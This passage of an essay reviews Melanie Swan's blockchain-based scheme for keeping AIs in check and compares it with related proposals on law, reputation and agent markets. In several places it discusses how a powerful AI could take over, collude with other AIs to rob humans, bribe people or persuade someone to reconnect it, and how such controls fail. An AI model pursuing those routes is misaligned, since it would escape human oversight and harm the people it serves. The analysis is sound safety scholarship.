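The "smart contract advocates" of Swan's book would protect an AI, or a person who had uploaded their mind to a computer, rather than protect people from AI. In the Technology and Society article, she pointed out that a smart contract can act for someone in a future they cannot foresee or control. A person might use one to arrange services if they became incapacitated in old age. An uploaded mind might have one that periodically checked the conditions the mind was running under and stored backups in several places. In the April 2015 IEET post, she suggested that such contracts would make digital minds feel more secure about their survival and make humans more comfortable about uploading themselves.

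Unchangeable code makes more sense for protecting an uploaded mind than for fixing an AI's goals. The owner of a data centre might want to slow the mind down to save electricity. The mind would be unable to bargain, so it would want a promise that the owner could not later change.

But an advocate would need an oracle to report the processor speed, memory and software version in the data centre. If the report showed less than the agreed minimum, the contract could pay another company to start the latest backup. Swan wrote in the April 2015 post that trustworthy oracles still had to be established.

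The company running the computer is the obvious source for such a report, but it also has the most to gain from a false one. The contract could instead ask five oracles and use the middle figure. The result would then stay within the range of the honest answers even if two oracles lied, but three liars could push it outside. Five oracles that all copied the company's data would be no better than one. Hashes could confirm that a backup matched the original, but not that a mind is running, let alone that it is being treated well.

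Swan also wanted oracles to supply contracts with the current technical standard for running a digital mind, since standards would keep improving. In her illustration, the contract informs its owner that they are running on "the current standard, Windows 36". This would keep an old contract up to date, but whoever published the standard could change the contract's requirements, or even lower them, without touching its code.

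An advocate that worked well could also undermine the reputation check. If a network shut out a malicious AI and its developers switched it off, the advocate would detect that its client had stopped running and pay to start a backup elsewhere. To prevent this, the contract would need an exception for justified shutdowns and an oracle to report which shutdowns were justified.

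## How the proposal compares with friendly AI research, and why few took it up

Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI whose own goals were good, while Swan wanted to arrange the AI's surroundings so that it would behave well whatever its goals were.

Yudkowsky had reason to doubt that this could work, because he thought an AI might improve itself very quickly and become stronger than the whole society around it. People keep their bargains partly because they need each other's goods and goodwill. An AI that strong could take what it wanted, so refusing to trade with it would not punish it.

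### Law or good values

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about the values of future robots and more about the law they would live under. He had just attended a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson compared the question to emigration. People who have to leave their country look for somewhere they can earn a living, buy things cheaply and not fear robbery or violence, rather than choosing a place by how its people answered a values survey.

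Hanson thought people should judge robots in the same way. Until robots are vastly more capable than humans, the best ones to live with are productive and law-abiding. Once robots far surpass them, humans would be like people who retire abroad, with little work to offer but savings to live on, and would need the robots to respect their property. Hanson thought this could work well as long as the robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves.

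Hanson's argument depends on each robot relying on the law for protection from the others, not on robots valuing the law for its own sake. This counters the objection that anyone who can build a robot to obey the law can presumably give it other good values too.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, was sceptical of Hanson's view but partly changed her mind after working out what makes law stable. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so a thief has to fight everyone. Without law, a powerful robot would have reason to rob a human whenever the property, minus the resources used to steal it, is worth more than anything the human might produce with it. Suppose a field is worth 100 to the robot, stealing it takes resources worth 30, and the human would grow crops worth 10. The robot gains 70 by stealing. With law, stealing the field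 might take resources worth 1,000 instead of 30.

The group could still decide to rob the humans together. Grace gave two reasons why it might not, neither dependent on human nature. The plotters would have to persuade a majority before anyone reported them, and everyone they approached would have good reason to stay out or expose them. A successful robbery would also set a precedent, so many of the robbers would have to fear being robbed next. She was less sure how much human law also depends on empathy and conformity, which AIs might not have.

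This protection disappears if one AI is more powerful than everyone else combined, because it is then a majority by itself. The protection also weakens as power concentrates, since three very powerful AIs could organise a takeover more easily than millions of weaker ones. Copies of a single model might find it easier still, because each could predict what the others would do. Grace also warned against any obvious line where the law might stop applying, such as separate legal systems for humans and machines.

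Swan is much closer to Hanson than to Yudkowsky. Her scheme replaces law with the network's rules and prison with exclusion from the network. The mixed society she imagined, with enhanced humans and uploaded minds as well as AIs, would blur the line between humans and AIs that worried Grace, although a reputation check for AIs alone would restore it. Most importantly, her scheme requires many AIs of comparable power, because exclusion hurts an AI only if the other members of the network together have something it cannot get by force. Swan described a great variety of minds but didn't explain why one of them wouldn't become far more powerful than the rest.

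### Swan's own doubts

Swan knew at least some of Yudkowsky's work, and in her August 2016 slides she credited him for a picture of the range of possible minds. In her answer to the 2015 Edge Question, *We Should Consider The Future World As One Of Multi-Species Intelligence* (Swan, 2015), she also stressed how different machine minds might be from human ones. She wrote that evolution would not have given machines the human drives for resources, status, mates and acceptance by a group, "at least in the same way".

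This is awkward for her proposal, which depends on AIs wanting resources and protecting their standing. Omohundro's earlier work on the drives that AIs might share offers a possible answer. Most goals take materials and computing power, so an AI would probably seek resources even without an instinct for acquiring them. But an AI that wants resources only as a means to its goals has no reason to prefer buying them to stealing them.

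In the Edge essay, Swan also acknowledged some drawbacks of ledgers. A contract made of code keeps running even when circumstances change. People can forgive, forget and start again because human memory is imperfect, but a machine's record is permanent. She thought such a record could be useful to people who want to monitor themselves. She did not discuss the problem it creates in a reputation system, where an agent that can never repair its record has no reputation left to protect.

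Swan conceded that blockchains were "perhaps not a full answer" and ranked them below "frameworks that put entities on the same plane of shared objectives". She also wanted people to stop classifying relations between humans and machines as friendly or unfriendly. She thought humans and machines should instead pursue growth, by which she meant the chance for each to realise its potential.

Here Swan moved towards Yudkowsky's side of the argument, because whether an AI shares an objective depends on what it wants. But she did not explain how an AI would come to share it. Growth is also a risky objective, because Yudkowsky's imaginary AI that converts the Solar System into computing hardware is growing too.

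### Similar proposals by other people

In late 2014, at almost the same time as Swan's first essay, Omohundro made a similar suggestion in an article for *AI Matters*, a newsletter for AI researchers. He called smart contracts "a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints" on AI systems. His examples were modest: self-driving cars have to follow the rules of the road, automated businesses have to follow securities law, and automated markets have to collect the right taxes. He did not propose judging an AI by its reputation, and he ended by saying the field needed many new ideas. He didn't cite Swan, and the two probably had the idea separately, since Ethereum had just made ambitious smart contracts look possible.

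Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, wrote about the connection between blockchains and AI safety on 4 July 2016, while the ether stolen from The DAO was still stuck in a contract. Buterin (2016) argued in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* that both groups were trying to control something clever and unpredictable with something simple and inflexible. AI researchers must choose a goal that a superintelligent system can't satisfy in a disastrous way. If they tell it to cure cancer, it might kill everyone, and if they forbid that, it might freeze everyone instead. Blockchain designers must write fixed rules that self-interested people can't exploit.

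Buterin drew practical lessons from cryptocurrency. He recommended building in delays, since The DAO's investors had a chance of rescue only because its rules made every action slow. He also suggested giving human curators enough power to stop an attack but not enough to carry out a serious one, and having several teams build the same safeguard separately, so that one team's mistake would be less likely to get through. These ideas would help to repair the unchangeable contracts that Swan favoured. But he admitted that the two problems differ in scale. In his comparison, cryptocurrency designers use rules with an IQ of 5 to control people with an IQ of 150, while AI safety researchers are people with an IQ of 150 trying to control machines with an IQ of 6,000. The theft from The DAO had just shown that designers could fail even at the easier task.

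The proposal most like Swan's came from Kristen Carlson, who worked in a neurosurgery department at Harvard Medical School. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) sets out eleven "axioms" for making advanced AI safe. The last is "social ostracism", in which people and machines refuse resources to an AI that misbehaves, much as customers boycott a company. They could organise this with petitions on a ledger, and smart contracts could automatically cut off the AI's access to technology if it broke an agreed set of principles.

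Carlson went further than Swan in two ways. Carlson defined good conduct, holding that all voluntary exchanges are moral and that force and fraud are not. Carlson also addressed the problem of a single dominant AI, conceding that the axioms alone do not seem to solve it. Carlson proposed using a ledger to lock the technology for each new generation of AI, so that many AIs of the current generation must agree before anyone can use it. Carlson thought a dangerous version would be much less likely to emerge with 500 AIs competing and checking one another than with only one. But this assumes that no AI can develop or steal the technology by itself, and that the 500 won't collude. Carlson also acknowledged that the definition of morality may not cover an AI so persuasive that people hand over control willingly.

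The paper reports no experiment. Its appendix has short proofs about the dangers of advanced AI, but does not prove that the axioms would prevent them. Carlson suggested that a game-theoretic proof or simulation might be the most important missing piece. The paper's 64 references include two works by Omohundro and none by Swan.

*A Reputation System for Artificial Societies* (2018), which came from work on the AI services marketplace SingularityNET, describes a reputation system for networks of AI agents. Swan wanted a consensus mechanism to enforce reputation, but this system bases consensus on reputation instead of computing power or money. An AI with a good record would therefore have power over the ledger as well as access to it. The paper also notes that the approach is circular, because assigning reputations well requires AI, and the network would need trustworthy AIs to find out which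 AIs are trustworthy.

People have continued to suggest the idea on AI safety forums. One newcomer asked whether a world run entirely on blockchains would keep a hostile AI in check, because transaction fees would bankrupt it or slow it down enough for people to abandon it. Others replied that the AI could move to an ordinary rented server, where it would run much faster, and that people would keep trading with it as long as it had something they wanted. When the newcomer answered that a computer cut off from the blockchain could do very little, the reply was that it could persuade someone to connect it.

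*when two bad ideas meet*, a 2019 blog post, made similar objections to a suggestion by an investor, Justin Chan, rather than to Swan or Carlson. Chan had suggested that AIs on a blockchain could reach a consensus that harming humans is bad. The blogger pointed out that someone could keep their AI off that blockchain, or build enough AIs to swing the consensus the other way. The first objection applies equally to Swan, as does the post's further point that AI is far more likely to hurt people through accidents and bad programming than through malice. The threat of a bad reputation can't deter an AI from causing harm that it doesn't detect.

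### Meetings between the two fields

Buterin's call for people in the fields to talk to each other had little immediate effect. Five years later, the entrepreneur Emerson Spartz reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and called it "important but little-known". He offered $100 for any post that applied ideas from cryptocurrency to existential risk and received at least 25 upvotes.

Organised meetings followed, including one on 7 May 2023, when speakers from both fields spent a day at Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro. The programme, *From Asimov’s Laws to Ethereum’s Protocol*, opens with a quotation from Buterin's essay. Nate Soares, the lead author of the corrigibility paper, took part in a discussion whose outline included the question of whether people could solve alignment by fixing the "context" in which they deploy AI, such as by reforming society. This is close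 to Swan's question, though the programme does not mention her. Another speaker, Barry Whitehat, proposed using cryptography to stop an AI from bribing people. If people can't prove that they followed the AI's instructions, it can't verify whether to pay them.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on early-stage technologies, held two larger workshops in San Francisco. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) reports that sixty people came to the first, including staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They worked on secure personal assistants, hidden back doors in AI models, collusion between AIs, and reliable identity systems. At the second, one of the eighteen talks had smart contracts in its title (Foresight Institute, *2024 AGI*, 2024). An Anthropic engineer spoke instead about limiting the flow of data out of a computing cluster so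 that thieves can't copy a model. When CoinDesk (2024) asked Foresight's chief executive, Allison Duettmann, how blockchains could make AI safer, she also put security first, citing the cryptocurrency world's experience with it.

By 2024, AI safety researchers were willing to learn from cryptography and computer security, but they showed much less interest in using consensus to decide which AIs deserve to trade.

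### Why so few researchers used Swan's idea

Swan's name is missing from several places where one might expect it. Omohundro and Carlson did not cite her, Buterin did not mention her, and she is not in the Zuzalu programme. The EA Forum's topic page *Blockchain technology* describes blockchains as possible investments or tools for altruistic projects and does not mention alignment. These few documents show that people could develop very similar ideas without her, but they do not include the main surveys of alignment research, so they can't prove that nobody in the field discussed her proposal.

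None of these people said why they passed Swan over, so the explanations that follow are mostly inference. Her publishing outside the field may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Omohundro was already well known among AI safety researchers and Buterin was famous, and their versions did not start a research programme either.

The lack of a formal model probably mattered more. Soares and colleagues gave other researchers a small model of the shutdown problem that they could try to improve. Swan gave them no formula for reputation, no definition of good conduct and no experiment to repeat. Her looser use of "friendly" would also have put off readers of Yudkowsky, who would have expected an explanation of how the AI's goals become good and found none.

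Her proposal also assumed a different future from the one most of the field was preparing for. Writing about the field in general and not Swan, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) say in *Distributional AGI Safety* that researchers developed most of today's safety and alignment methods with a single powerful AI in mind. Their examples include training a model on human feedback and monitoring its written reasoning. To someone worried about one overwhelmingly powerful AI, a plan that needs many AIs of similar strength leaves out the hardest case. This is probably the most important reason few took up the proposal, because it would apply even if Swan had supplied the mathematics.

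Distrust of blockchain enthusiasts may also have limited interest in the proposal. The 2019 blogger complained that people interested in cryptocurrencies were "injecting blockchains into everything". That is one critic's opinion of another proposal, but Swan's claim in Cointelegraph to have found what "solves" the Friendly AI problem was unlikely to reassure sceptics.

### Markets and reputations for AI agents

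Interest in societies of AIs has grown now that companies deploy many AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. For example, an agent asked for a financial report might have a second agent find news and company filings, a third extract the figures, and a fourth analyse them. A world of many limited agents would suit Swan's proposal much better than a world with one dominant AI.

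Swan's system would also have a danger that she did not consider. A group of agents can act as a unit, as a corporation does, and cause harm even if every member has an excellent reputation. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to monitor groups as well as individuals, by looking for tasks that no member could do alone and for tight clusters of agents that keep working together.

Their plan manages agents' reputations only as one safeguard among many, because they think no single measure is likely to be enough. It has four layers: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. Agents would trade in a market kept apart from the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure, and a person would check their payments, messages and code before these affected the outside world. Swan relied on an AI needing the network, whereas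 this plan tries to prevent agents from operating anywhere else.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Virtual Agent Economies*, an earlier paper from the same group, that keeping such a market separate would be difficult. They expect that without deliberate action, agents will end up trading in an economy wide open to the human one. No single company or government can prevent this, because the separation depends on what everyone else allows. They suggest giving agents their own currency as a partial barrier, so that a crash among fast-trading agents would be less likely to spread to the human economy. Blockchains have a smaller role in the paper, such as recording which agents contributed to a scientific result so that each gets its share of the reward.

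The DeepMind researchers probably arrived at these ideas independently of Swan. The precedents they name in *Distributional AGI Safety* all come from AI research and economics: Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI as a collection of specialised services, research on cooperative AI by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, and work by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh on economies of AI agents.

Other recent authors give blockchains a much bigger role. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes a system in which AI agents own assets, build up "reputation capital" and trade with humans as equals. Xu sees an advantage in letting agents join without permission, but Swan's check works only if the network can withhold permission. A survey, *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), is more cautious. It finds uses for blockchains in identity, authorisation, record-keeping and payment, but describes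 them as "a shared trust layer rather than a replacement for agent security".
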